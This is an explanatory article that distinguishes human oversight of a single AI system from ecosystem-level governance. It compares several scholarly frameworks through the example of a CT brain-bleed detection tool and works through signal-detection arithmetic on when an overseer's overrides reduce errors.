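# Governing the AI ecosystem and overseeing a single AI system: how the two differ and why it matters

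## Two things that are both called oversight

Lawmakers and scholars often use the word "oversight" for two different activities in artificial intelligence (AI). In one, a person watches a particular AI system at work and corrects or stops it when it goes wrong. In the other, institutions decide who may use which AI systems and on what conditions, and track what all those systems do in combination. Because the word covers both, a rule that a system must operate "under human oversight" can leave open who has to do what.

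*Process-level human oversight*, or *human oversight* for short, means people monitoring one AI system in use, with the power to correct, override or stop it. *Ecosystem-level governance* means the rules and institutions that act on many systems, developers and users at once, through market admission, duties, audits, incident reporting and enforcement. The "ecosystem" is all AI systems, together with the companies that build them and the organisations that use them. Both labels are descriptive. No author or statute has fixed their meaning, and other writers draw the line elsewhere or use other names.

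### A tool that looks for bleeding in the brain

A patient arrives in an emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan of the head. Software highlights suspicious regions in the images and estimates the probability of an acute haemorrhage. A radiologist reads the scan alongside the software's results and writes the report that the emergency doctors will act on. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, works through a case like this in detail.

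Calcium deposits, patient movement during the scan, or a scanner unlike the ones that produced its training data can cause the tool to raise a false alarm or miss a bleed. A false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment. A missed bleed can be worse, because a radiologist who relies on the tool to sort urgent scans from routine ones may take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

Suppose the tool flags a haemorrhage, but the radiologist sees that the bright spot is a calcification, overrides the flag and reports no bleed. This is process-level human oversight, in which one person corrects one output in time to help one patient. The correction does not change the tool, which may raise the same false flag tomorrow in another hospital, for a colleague with less time to look.

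The medical device regulator decides whether the tool can enter the market, receives incident reports from the hospitals that use it, and can take it off the market. According to Gaube and colleagues, regulators can order the developer to retrain the system, restrict its deployment, impose sanctions or withdraw its certification, and they learn of problems through audits, mandatory notifications and alerts about adverse events. Nobody at the regulator reads the patient's scan or could amend the report on it. The regulator's role is ecosystem-level governance because it can see problems across hospitals and make decisions that bind all of them.

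The hospital's own safety committee sits between the radiologist and the regulator. Committees like this include senior radiologists and clinical safety staff, who look for patterns that can't be seen in a single scan, such as a shift in how often the tool raises an alert, a cluster of disagreements between the tool and its readers, or errors that fall mostly on one group of patients. The committee can limit the tool to certain patients, suspend it, or press the vendor for an update, but it has no authority outside the hospital.

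### Four questions

Four questions separate these levels: who acts, on what object, when, and with what power. For the CT tool, the answers run as follows.

| | Radiologist | Hospital safety committee | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The clinician who reads the scan | Senior radiologists and safety staff | A public authority outside the hospital |
| On what object? | One output: the flag on one patient's scan | One system, across all the scans in one hospital | A population of systems: the tool wherever hospitals use it, and other tools like it |
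| When? | During the reading, before the report goes out | At scheduled audits and after incidents | Before the tool reaches the market, and for as long as it stays there |
| With what power? | Ignore, correct or override the output | Restrict or suspend use in the hospital; demand an update | Grant or withdraw certification; order retraining; impose sanctions |

The object of oversight matters most, and it tends to determine the other answers. Handling a single flag takes clinical skill and a few minutes, while overseeing every hospital's copy of the tool requires records from all those hospitals and legal authority over a company that may be in another country.

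Asking only who acts can mislead, because one person may fill several roles. Gaube and colleagues make this point about the radiologist. When she overrides a flag, she oversees one output. When she notices that the tool keeps making the same mistake and reports the pattern, she gives the committee its evidence. She may do both within the same hour and at the same screen. Conversely, an inspector from the regulator may open a single patient's file, but her decision will affect every hospital that has the tool.

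Timing alone is not enough to identify the level of oversight. The radiologist has to act before the report goes out, while a committee can work from data collected over weeks. But the hospital also makes a choice before the first scan, when it decides whether to buy the tool. And Gaube and colleagues describe what they call compliance oversight, the enforcement of regulations and contracts, as monitoring in real time.

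In the CT case, the regulator has powers the radiologist lacks, but it cannot do everything she can. It can withdraw the tool, but it cannot remove only the false flags, so withdrawal also stops the correct ones, including the flag that would have caught a bleed at four in the morning. The radiologist can accept or reject flags scan by scan, but she cannot protect a patient whose scan she never sees. Increasing the powers of either would leave the other's task unchanged.

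The committee is hard to classify. It watches one system in use and can stop it, as in human oversight, but its methods (audits, incident logs, rules about which patients the tool may assess) look more like governance on a small scale. For a committee in one hospital, human oversight seems the better label because the committee oversees a single system. A committee that sets conditions for every AI product across a chain of fifty hospitals does daily work that resembles a regulator's, though it has none of a regulator's legal authority over the developers. The label changes somewhere between these two committees, and it is hard to say exactly where. A writer who gives the four answers tells the reader what matters about either committee, whichever label the writer picks.

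### In the loop, on the loop, in command

An older vocabulary sorts human control by how closely a person is involved in each decision. The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a decision and acts on it. A *human in the loop* must approve each decision before it takes effect. A *human on the loop* lets the system act by itself, watches it, and steps in when needed. The debate on autonomous weapons helped spread both terms. In a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty distinguished weapons that fire only on a person's command from weapons that fire by themselves while a person can still abort. Machine-learning engineers also use "human in the loop" to mean people who help train a model, for instance by choosing or labelling its data.

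One device can combine the two arrangements. Gaube and colleagues describe automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes, in which a sensor measures glucose and a pump gives insulin. The system adjusts the background supply of insulin by itself, often while the patient sleeps, and the patient can suspend it at any time, so the patient is on the loop. For the larger dose at mealtimes, the system only makes a recommendation, which the patient accepts or changes, so the patient is in the loop. The CT tool can also combine the two. Its flag does not affect the diagnosis until the radiologist signs the report. But if the hospital also lets the software move suspected bleeds to the top of the reading list, nobody approves each change, and the staff can only notice when the order looks wrong.

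Both terms describe a person's relation to one system's decisions, so they belong to the process level. The term *human in command* is broader. Its best-known European definition comes from the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which the European Commission published in April 2019 and which were written by a high-level expert group it had set up. The guidelines present the three approaches together as ways to achieve oversight.

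The expert group defined human in the loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of a system, and said that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. It defined human on the loop a little more broadly than usual, to include intervention during the system's design as well as monitoring of its operation. It defined human in command as both the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its broader economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and the ability to decide when and how to use the system in a particular situation. The group said that the second ability could include deciding not to use the system, deciding how much discretion people keep while they use it, or ensuring that someone can override its decisions.

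That definition already covers both levels. The radiologist can override a decision, and the committee can decide to keep the tool away from certain patients. The broader economic and societal impact is a different kind of thing to oversee. For example, nobody watching one tool on one night shift can tell whether hospitals that rely on such tools will train fewer radiologists. Overseeing that impact requires someone to collect information from many places and have the authority to act on it.

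The group described a capability but assigned it to no one, so the human in command might be a hospital director, a regulator or a parliament. It also used one name for all the levels. Because the guidelines were non-binding, the definition gave nobody a duty to build the capability.

The phrase was older. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, had adopted an opinion on AI and its effects on society on 31 May 2017 (EESC, 2017). In *Artificial Intelligence*, the press release about the opinion, its rapporteur Catelijne Muller called for a human-in-command approach, by which she meant more than technical control. She said people should also decide whether, when and how to use AI, and gave medical decisions as an example of something a society might or might not want to hand over. A radiologist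 with an override button has no say in that choice, which other people have made before a flag appears on her screen.

The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats human oversight of a single system as a form of governance, then separates the two within a few lines. It lists human in the loop, on the loop and in command as examples of "governance mechanisms", so even the approval of a single decision counts as governance. The next sentence requires that public authorities can exercise their oversight powers in line with their mandates, so "oversight" there means the work of regulators. The paper then states that, other things being equal, a system over which a human can exercise less oversight needs more extensive testing and stricter governance. This rule only makes sense if human oversight and governance are separate things, because it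 calls for stricter governance when there is less human oversight.

### Narrow and wide senses of "human oversight"

Scholars differ as much as officials do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) clearly states the narrow sense. The paper surveys 41 policies and proposes review by institutions in place of reliance on individual overseers. In a footnote, Green limits the term "human oversight" to "human judgment at the moment an algorithm renders a specific prediction or decision". His example is a judge who decides whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. He distinguishes this from more democratic and institutional ways for people to govern algorithms, such as people's councils and public task forces. By his definition, the radiologist's override counts as human oversight, but the committee's suspension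 of the tool and the regulator's withdrawal of it do not.

Gaube and colleagues use the wide sense, counting the radiologist, the hospital's safety board and the regulator as human overseers in what they call the real-time, systemic and compliance layers. They treat legal provisions as part of a broader setting that affects oversight from outside, so a regulator who enforces the rules on medical devices is an overseer, but the legislature that wrote those rules is not. Other models define their layers differently. The *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) divides each oversight measure in the draft of the EU's AI Act, the law that now requires human oversight of high-risk systems, into a technical, a socio-technical and a governance layer.

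The sense of "oversight" being used affects what a piece of evidence can prove. Green concludes from research on how people work with algorithms that people cannot reliably perform the oversight functions that policies assign to them. This conclusion applies to the judge with the risk score and, by extension, the radiologist with the flag. It does not address whether a regulator can spot a faulty tool from the incident reports of two hundred hospitals. A critic who cites Green against "human oversight" in the wide sense of Gaube and colleagues would need other evidence for the part about regulators.

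## How scholars draw the line

Green uses the term "human oversight" only for a person judging a single output, while Gaube and colleagues extend it to regulators. Scholars have also built frameworks that sort every kind of supervision, from a click on a screen to a law, into categories. The three frameworks compared here all distinguish the work of a person at a screen from that of an institution, but they differ on where the boundary lies and which side should be called "oversight".

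### Layers and phases

The earliest of the three comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats and scholars often call for "meaningful human control" of these weapons. In *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2020) objected that most definitions of the phrase cover only one operator and one weapon. They wanted a framework that also included the institutions around them.

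One framework adapts three layers from an existing model of cyberspace. The technical layer is the device and its software, the socio-technical layer is people working with the device, and the governance layer is the institutions that govern what those people do. "Control" means something different in each. In the technical layer, it is a feedback loop, like a thermostat that compares room temperature with the setting and turns the heating on or off. In the socio-technical layer, it is one agent's power to influence another's behaviour. In the governance layer, it is an institution's supervision of the people who act.

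Combining the three layers with three periods (before, during and after deployment) gives a grid of nine cells. Verdiesen and colleagues illustrated each cell with an instrument from the Dutch armed forces.

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Supervision in advance: a UN or NATO mission mandate | Nothing in the literature; in Dutch practice, the targeting process | Review: an evaluation of the mission for parliament |
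| Socio-technical | Control measures set in advance: rules of engagement | Ongoing control: a forward air controller, who directs the release of weapons | Accounting for what happened: a report that reaches the public prosecutor |
| Technical | Input: the level of control set for the weapon | Feedback: the guidance of a missile in flight | Output: a destroyed target, and an assessment of the damage |

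When Verdiesen and colleagues filled the grid from academic literature, they found nothing to put in the cell for governance during deployment. They found institutions that authorise a mission beforehand and review it afterwards, but none that watches while the weapon is in use. They show how this gap weakens other parts of the grid. No institution can supervise the operator's ongoing control, and the final review relies on the operator's account of what happened, which no independent body can confirm.

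Dutch practice seemed to fill the empty cell with the targeting process, a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the results. The authors were not satisfied, because no independent institution monitors the process, and soldiers who break the law answer to a military court only later. So whether the cell is empty depends on whether a procedure that the armed forces run themselves during deployment is enough to fill it.

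Autonomous weapons leave another gap in the cell for ongoing human control. The authors hold that even a fully autonomous weapon has only "executive autonomy", meaning that people set its goals and it selects the means. But the means include every specific action that leads to a strike, so no operator directs those actions. The authors leave open whether an operator could keep up with the speed and complexity of a partly autonomous weapon.

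They call the governance level "the most important level for oversight" because they follow the political scientist Mark Bovens in defining accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An order or a regulation can control behaviour without this exchange, and an operator could control a weapon perfectly and still answer to nobody. An institution has to provide the forum. They add that weak governance before deployment affects every other cell, down to the weapon's output. Their argument is conceptual, and they give no evidence that institutions prevent more wrongful strikes than well-trained operators do.

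The grid applies fairly easily to the tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. In the technical layer, the scan is the input, the flag is the output, and an automatic warning that the tool is flagging scans unusually often would be a form of feedback. In the socio-technical layer, the radiologist learns the tool's weaknesses before use, checks its flags during use, and reports discrepancies afterwards. In the governance layer, the regulator certifies the tool before use and investigates after a serious incident.

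The difficulty is that "deployment" can refer to periods of very different lengths. A missile's deployment may last minutes, but a hospital may use the tool for years. If deployment means the reading of one scan, the safety committee's monthly review comes afterwards, and the cell for governance during deployment is empty, as it was in the literature on weapons. If it means the whole period of use, the review happens during deployment and fills the cell. The shorter period is the one that matters to the patient, because no institution provides oversight while the radiologist reads her scan.

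### Control as the opposite of oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, adopted this grid and divided it in two. They define *control* as operational, covering the technical and socio-technical layers before and during use. *Oversight* covers the governance layer at all times and every layer after the event. Control therefore occupies four of the nine cells and oversight five, and the two together are called *supervision*. Control is meant to prevent a failure, while oversight is meant to detect it, repair it, or give people a reason to prevent the next one.

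The radiologist exercises control when she overrides a flag. Certification by the regulator is oversight, even though nobody has yet used the tool on a patient, because certifying is an act of governance. The committee's monthly review is oversight because it examines what has already happened. If the committee then has the tool switched off, that is control. Manheim and Homewood accept that oversight can prevent a failure only through some act of control.

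Manheim and Homewood took the distinction between control and oversight from a study of boards of directors, Cullen and Brennan's *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight* (2017). As Manheim and Homewood report the definitions, control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself.

Cullen and Brennan studied the boards of investment funds through 25 interviews with 21 directors in Ireland, then held a six-hour focus group to check whether their theory matched the directors' experience. A fund's board formally appoints the investment manager and other service providers, but the financial company that launches the fund selects them. That company also selects the directors and makes the strategic decisions, which it then asks the board to ratify. Cullen and Brennan concluded that such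 boards can only oversee. They expect the same of other boards that have legal responsibility but little power, such as those of subsidiaries and state-owned bodies. Manheim and Homewood describe the study as one of boards that control companies, which makes the finding sound more general than it is.

Cullen and Brennan separate control from oversight by how much influence a body has, whereas Manheim and Homewood separate them by timing and level. For example, a regulator that withdraws the CT tool's certificate terminates its use in every hospital, which is control by the definition quoted above. Manheim and Homewood would call it oversight because the regulator acts at the governance level. They therefore use "oversight" for both a fund board with almost no power and a regulator with a great deal of it.

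They go on to divide oversight by how closely people are involved and by what it is for. In active oversight, people watch or test the system themselves. In passive oversight nobody watches continuously, and people respond to an alert, a complaint or a report. Either may serve to prevent a failure or to repair one, and some passive oversight does neither directly. It records failures, or makes them costly, so that people take more care in future. In a hospital with the CT tool, the combinations might look like this:

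- Active and preventive: before anyone relies on the tool, specialists try to make it fail by giving it scans with calcifications and motion blur.
- Passive and preventive: an alarm tells a safety officer that the alert rate has jumped, and she suspends the tool before it misleads more readers.
- Active and remedial: a duty radiologist watches the reading list that the software has reordered, and moves a misplaced scan back to the top.
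- Passive and remedial: a patient complains, and a senior radiologist rereads the scan and corrects the report.
- Passive and anticipatory: the hospital reports a near miss so that other hospitals can avoid it, or a court holds the developer liable and other developers take note.

Repair helps only if someone can still reverse or limit the harm. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which sometimes discover a fraud in time to reverse the transaction. A radiologist who finds a missed bleed a month later may be too late to reverse the harm. The boundaries between the types are also unclear. Manheim and Homewood call anomaly detection preventive in their text, but in their table of oversight methods they list it among reviews done after the event.

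They propose this vocabulary because they think official documents lack one. They say three influential texts refer to human oversight without making clear what it means: the EU's AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They criticise the AI Act most strongly. In their view, it asserts without evidence that oversight works and leaves standards bodies to decide what meaningful oversight would be. They offer much less argument about the other two texts. They worry that a company can meet a vague requirement by adding a person who ticks a box, in a system that wasn't designed to respect that person's judgement.

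### Oversight wrapped around the task

Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a layer of control and safety, not as something separate from control, so overriding an output is part of oversight. They mainly distinguish doing the work from overseeing it. The *task layer* contains the job, the AI system, anyone who does the job with it, and the organisation's rules for doing it. The *oversight layer* surrounds the task layer and has matching parts: the job of overseeing, the tools for it, the people assigned to it, and the rules they follow.

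In the CT case, the task layer includes the search for a haemorrhage, the software, the clinicians who read its flags, and the clinical protocols. The oversight layer includes the senior radiologists who audit diagnoses, the safety officers who look for a decline in the tool's performance, and the software that stores the records they need. The radiologist belongs to both layers because she uses the tool while making her diagnosis and oversees it when she overrides it.

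The other two frameworks do not separate the user from the overseer, and this separation affects which actions count as oversight. Gaube and colleagues say that oversight has to be deliberate, which means an organisation must give someone the role and train them for it. The radiologist's override is human oversight if the hospital has done this, but not if it installed the software without telling anyone to check it. In that case, the radiologist is a careful user who happened to notice a problem.

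They then divide the oversight layer into at least three types, based more on what an intervention changes than on when it happens. Real-time oversight changes a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight changes the tool or how people work with it, such as through retraining, a new interface or a different order of reading. Compliance oversight makes an organisation meet its legal and contractual duties.

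The paper calls the wider setting, which includes the law, a "risk-mitigation ecosystem", meaning the measures that reduce risk rather than the whole population of AI systems. Its examples differ on where oversight ends and this wider setting begins. In the first description of compliance oversight, the overseer is a compliance officer inside a hospital who uses patient reports to order retraining. In the detailed radiology case, the compliance layer also includes regulators and accreditation bodies. In the air traffic control case, it consists of internal staff who cooperate with outside regulators. Different sub-teams wrote these cases, and the authors chose not to make them uniform.

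Compliance oversight falls partly under human oversight and partly under ecosystem-level governance. A hospital's compliance officer and a regulator belong to the same layer because they enforce the same kind of rule, even though their decisions differ greatly in reach.

### The same act under different names

The table applies each framework's definitions to the CT tool.

| Act | Verdiesen and colleagues | Manheim and Homewood | Gaube and colleagues |
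|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist overrides one flag | Ongoing control, in the socio-technical layer | Control | Real-time oversight |
| The hospital committee reviews a month of alerts | Governance, during or after use depending on what counts as deployment | Oversight | Systemic oversight |
| The regulator certifies the tool before sale | Governance before use | Preventive oversight | Compliance oversight |
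| The regulator withdraws the certificate after incidents | Governance after use | Regulatory oversight | Compliance oversight |
| A law makes the developer liable for missed bleeds | Governance | Passive oversight | Outside oversight, in the wider risk-mitigation ecosystem |
| Name for the whole | Comprehensive human oversight | Supervision | Human oversight |

The frameworks contradict each other most clearly on how to classify the radiologist. Manheim and Homewood classify a human in the loop, who approves each output, as a form of control. Gaube and colleagues classify the same person as the most immediate form of oversight. Verdiesen and colleagues use both words. They call what the operator does "ongoing control" and the complete grid "comprehensive human oversight", but they also use "oversight" for the specific function of the governance layer.

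These differences in definition matter when the terms appear in contracts. Suppose a contract requires two hospitals to use the CT tool "with human oversight". At the first, a radiologist signs every report, but nobody examines the tool's past performance. At the second, the software issues reports on apparently normal scans by itself, and a committee audits them each month. In Manheim and Homewood's vocabulary, the first hospital has control but no oversight of its own, while the second has oversight but no human control over those reports. In the vocabulary of Gaube and colleagues, both have human oversight, though each lacks a layer that the other has. A lawyer for either hospital could therefore cite a respectable source to argue that it had complied with the contract. Yet neither arrangement protects patients against both a single error by the tool and a gradual decline in its performance.

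### The inspector at the end of the line

Manheim and Homewood give an example that is hard to classify under their distinction between control and oversight. A person at the end of an automated production line inspects the products and rejects the bad ones. A manager can describe the same arrangement equally well as two systems or as one. If the line and the inspector are separate, the inspection counts as remedial oversight, because the line has finished its work by the time the inspector sees a product. If they form one system whose output is the products that leave the factory, the inspection happens before the output, and the inspector is a human in the loop who exercises control.

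The CT tool's boundary can also be drawn in two ways. If the system is the software alone, its output is the flag, and the radiologist's override comes afterwards. If the system includes the radiologist, its output is the signed report, and the override comes before it. Part of the disagreement over the radiologist is therefore about where the system's boundary lies. Gaube and colleagues place the overseer outside the system she oversees, while Manheim and Homewood place her inside it when they speak of a human in the loop.

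Manheim and Homewood treat the boundary as a management decision about how to document a system, and they deny that it is only a matter of words. An invented example illustrates their point. Suppose a factory's machine turns out 1,000 parts a day, of which 50 are defective, and an inspector catches 45. Documented as a single system, the factory ships 5 bad parts a day, a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. Documented as two parts, it has a machine that fails 5 per cent of the time and an inspector who catches 90 per cent of the failures. Now suppose the machine deteriorates and makes 100 bad parts a day, and the inspector works harder and catches 95. The single-system failure rate is still 0.5 per cent. Only the two-part figures show that the machine's failure rate has doubled and that the factory now relies on the inspector's extra effort. A hospital that counts only the errors in signed reports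 could overlook a doubling of false flags in the same way.

The choice of boundary has consequences, but it is still a choice, which weakens the part of the definition that relies on timing. "Before" and "after" are relative to an output, and the output changes with the boundary. One could instead time an intervention relative to the harm. Wherever the manager draws the boundary, the inspector stops a bad part before it reaches a customer, and the radiologist rejects a false flag before anyone treats the patient. This works for single cases, but it fails for institutions because a regulator that withdraws the tool after twenty missed bleeds acts too late for those patients and in time for later ones.

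The part of the definition that relies on level holds up better. Only someone who manages both sides of a boundary can move it. A factory manager can decide whether the factory's inspector belongs to the production system, and a hospital can decide the same about its radiologists or even its safety committee. But a hospital cannot declare the regulator part of its CT service, because it neither employs the regulator nor sets its duties. A state that runs both the hospitals and the body that inspects them can move that boundary, so people have good reason to ask how independent its inspectors are.

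### A continuum or a line

One could drop the line between control and oversight and speak only of degrees, since many real arrangements shift between the two. Manheim and Homewood discuss *variable autonomy*, a design in which the division of work between person and machine can change. At one extreme the person steps in only when needed, and at the other she makes every substantive decision and the machine only advises. They admit that this "blurs the distinction or bridges the gap" between control and oversight.

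*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes three positions for human oversight: in the loop, on the loop, and *over the loop*, where a person sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume rises. Review from over the loop can cover any number of cases, but the reviewer learns of harm to an individual late. The paper recommends combining the positions according to what is at stake, with individual approval for high-value decisions and vulnerable people. A hospital could require a signature on every scan of a child and rely on monitoring for some of the other scans. The radiologist's approval and the committee's review would then be different points on one scale of oversight, and the hospital could move cases along it.

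Verdiesen and colleagues describe a philosophical version of this distinction by Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, who arrange people and organisations by how close their reasons are to a system's behaviour. Several of them, including companies and states, can control one system at the same time. For the CT tool, the radiologist's reason for rejecting this flag is very close, the hospital's wish to shorten waiting times is further away, and a legislature's concern for patients is further still.

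Verdiesen and colleagues, one of whom helped devise that scale, think it leaves out the design of institutions, even though accountability requires a forum with the power to demand an explanation. This is a good reason to distinguish governing the ecosystem from overseeing a single system, since a radiologist who monitors an AI tool more closely still needs a separate body to hold her to account.

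Cullen and Brennan add a practical reason. They warn of an "expectations gap", in which investors neglect their own powers because they assume a board is in control, and regulators write rules for a role the board cannot perform. A hospital would fall into the same gap if it assumed the regulator was watching the tool while the regulator was waiting for the hospital's incident reports. Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue, boredom and fading skill as failures of human control, whereas outside oversight fails because it detects harm late or cannot reverse it. Adding a radiologist to the night shift helps with fatigue but doesn't help a regulator that receives its reports six months late.

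The argument for a continuum is convincing about how closely people check a system. A person can check every output, one in ten, or only the monthly totals, and there is no natural break between these. The argument is much less convincing about authority over other organisations. The hospital committee cannot order the developer to retrain the tool for everyone else, however strict it becomes. The committee of the fifty-hospital chain remains an awkward case because it oversees many hospitals but answers to the same owner as the radiologists whose work it reviews.

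## How human oversight of one system works

Each check of an AI system follows the same cycle, however closely people check it. In the terms used by Gaube and colleagues, the overseer monitors what the system does, assesses the risk of harm from a problem, decides whether to act, and intervenes. They describe these steps as a loop because every intervention changes the work the overseer then monitors. A safety committee goes through the same loop as a radiologist, but more slowly and with more data. Most experiments on overseers, however, involve people who judge single outputs, as the radiologist does.

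### How each step can fail

Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring: the right information is available, the overseer notices it, and she interprets it correctly. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and the tool that looks for bleeding in the brain starts to raise false flags on its images. If only the IT department knows that the tool has never processed images from this scanner, the radiologist doesn't have the information she needs. If the software shows a warning in small grey type among twenty other labels, she may overlook it. And she may take the tool's low confidence in a flag as a sign of a faint bleed, when the cause is the unfamiliar scanner. The hospital would have to fix the first failure by sharing the information, the second by redesigning the screen, and the third by training the radiologist. Even then, she would miss patterns that show up only across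 many scans, which the safety committee has to look for.

The overseer assesses a risk by comparing what she has seen with the goals of the oversight. If the system wrongly flags bleeding on a scan, the error does little harm when a colleague rereads the scan within minutes, but it can do serious harm when the patient has had a stroke and needs a clot-dissolving drug, which doctors withhold from someone who is bleeding. This step fails when nobody has told the overseer which risks she is there to reduce, or when she can't foresee the consequences of an error.

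Overseers can assess a system correctly and still make the wrong decision about whether to intervene. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that sharing responsibility would lead neither overseer to act. They recommend clear guidelines on whether and when to intervene.

To intervene, an overseer needs permission, skill, a willingness to take responsibility, and a correct understanding of the situation. The action also has to be feasible, given the time and money it takes and what it might disrupt. For example, a radiologist may have full authority to override an AI tool's flag but let it stand because her department rewards her for the number of scans she completes. Or she may want to switch the tool off at four in the morning but find this impractical because the whole reading list depends on it.

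### Conditions for an effective overseer

What has to be true of the overseer herself? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change the system or its effects. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for software that assesses university applicants it may be enough that she can disregard its output. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
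- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that reduces it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find the job so dull that she cannot keep her mind on it.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, and gives the interests of users and others suitable weight. A racist overseer of university admissions could use the power to override against the applicants of colour whom the software ranks highly.

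On their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. If a hospital gives a radiologist ten seconds per scan, she may lack the knowledge to spot a missed bleed. In that case, she is neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible for the miss, regardless of her job description.

Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer. They expect only training to help with all four conditions. Time pressure threatens causal power and knowledge, since a button that works for a split second is little use. Exhaustion and *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, can undermine everything except causal power. A role conflict affects intentions, as in their example of a human resources manager who has to keep the hiring software fair and also invite only the best candidates.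 Accountability can help or hinder, because an overseer who must justify herself may pay closer attention, but one who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding the system.

The conditions help to diagnose a bad arrangement, but Sterz and colleagues deliberately left open how much knowledge or power is sufficient, because the answer varies with the setting. Gaube and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe. An alert and well-meaning radiologist with full authority could fail that test if she introduced more errors than she removed, so assessing her oversight requires counting both.

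### Monitoring as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as *signal detection*, the task of telling a signal from noise when the evidence is imperfect. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, had already applied this idea to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs.

For the radiologist, wrong outputs are the signal and correct ones are noise. Wrong outputs look more suspicious to her on average, but the two groups overlap because some correct flags look odd and some mistaken ones look ordinary. She overrides an output when her suspicion passes a certain level, called her *decision threshold*.

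Two rates describe how she does. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right outputs that she overrides. These false alarms are her own mistakes, as distinct from the tool's false flags, so "wrongful overrides" is a clearer name for them here. Her *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

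The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If her levels of suspicion for right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves. At a d′ of 0, she can't tell wrong outputs from right ones.

An example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why both rates are necessary. Two people study 25 faces and then try to pick them out from among 25 new ones. One recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and mistakes 16 per cent of the new ones for old. The other recognises 98 per cent of the old faces but mistakes half the new ones for old. The first person gets 84 per cent of the answers right and the second 74 per cent, yet both have a d′ of 2. Their memories are equally good, but the second person says "old"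 more readily.

A radiologist who overrides the tool more often than her colleagues may be better at spotting its errors (higher sensitivity) or may only need less evidence before she overrides (a lower threshold). People who keep watch for a long time tend to detect less, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that either lower sensitivity or a changed threshold can cause this decline. Many common tests of vigilance cannot separate the two, they add, in some cases because people raise too few false alarms during the test. A tired radiologist may no longer see the tool's errors, or she may see them as well as ever but want stronger evidence before she overrides. Instructions and incentives can change how much evidence she requires, but they won't improve her ability to see errors.

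### A thousand scans

Suppose the tool assesses 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. The overseer corrects 60 per cent of these errors, which leaves 20. She also overrides 5 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 47.5 errors on average. The total rises from 50 to 67.5, so the hospital would have made fewer errors without her.

At a hit rate of 60 per cent, she reduces the total only if she introduces fewer than 30 errors. Her rate of wrongful overrides must therefore stay below 30 in 950, or about 3.2 per cent. In general, oversight reduces the number of errors only if

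hit rate × share of wrong outputs > false-alarm rate × share of right outputs

If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one. She will therefore override more right outputs than wrong ones unless she is at least 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. In the example she is only 12 times as likely, so most of her overrides replace right outputs.

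The rates are invented, and the calculation holds only if the reviewer checks every output, nobody catches her mistakes later, and every error counts the same. There must also be only two possible answers, so that overriding a wrong output always corrects it and overriding a right one always produces an error.

Her d′ in the example is about 1.9. The table shows what the same overseer would achieve with other thresholds if the bell curves have equal width.

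| Overseer | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overridden | Errors left in 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| Strict threshold: overrides only when very suspicious | 27% | 0.6% | about 42 |
| Threshold in the example | 60% | 5% | 67.5 |
| Loose threshold: overrides on slight suspicion | 90% | 27% | about 260 |

A strict threshold is close to the best she can do. With it, she lets almost three-quarters of the tool's errors through but still improves the result. A manager who counted only the errors she caught would prefer the loose threshold, even though it leads to five times as many errors as the tool makes on its own.

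The calculation changes if some errors are worse than others. In the original example, she adds about 1.6 errors for each one she removes, so oversight is still worthwhile if the errors she removes are, on average, more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the ones she adds. In a head CT, a missed bleed is often worse than a false alarm. A wrongful override can cause either, since she might dismiss a real bleed or report one that isn't there, so a hospital would need to count missed bleeds and false alarms separately.

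A more accurate tool is harder to improve on. An overseer might correct 60 per cent of a tool's errors but wrongly change 5 per cent of its correct results. If the tool made only 10 errors in 1,000 cases, she would raise the total to 53.5. If it made 200, she would cut the total to 120.

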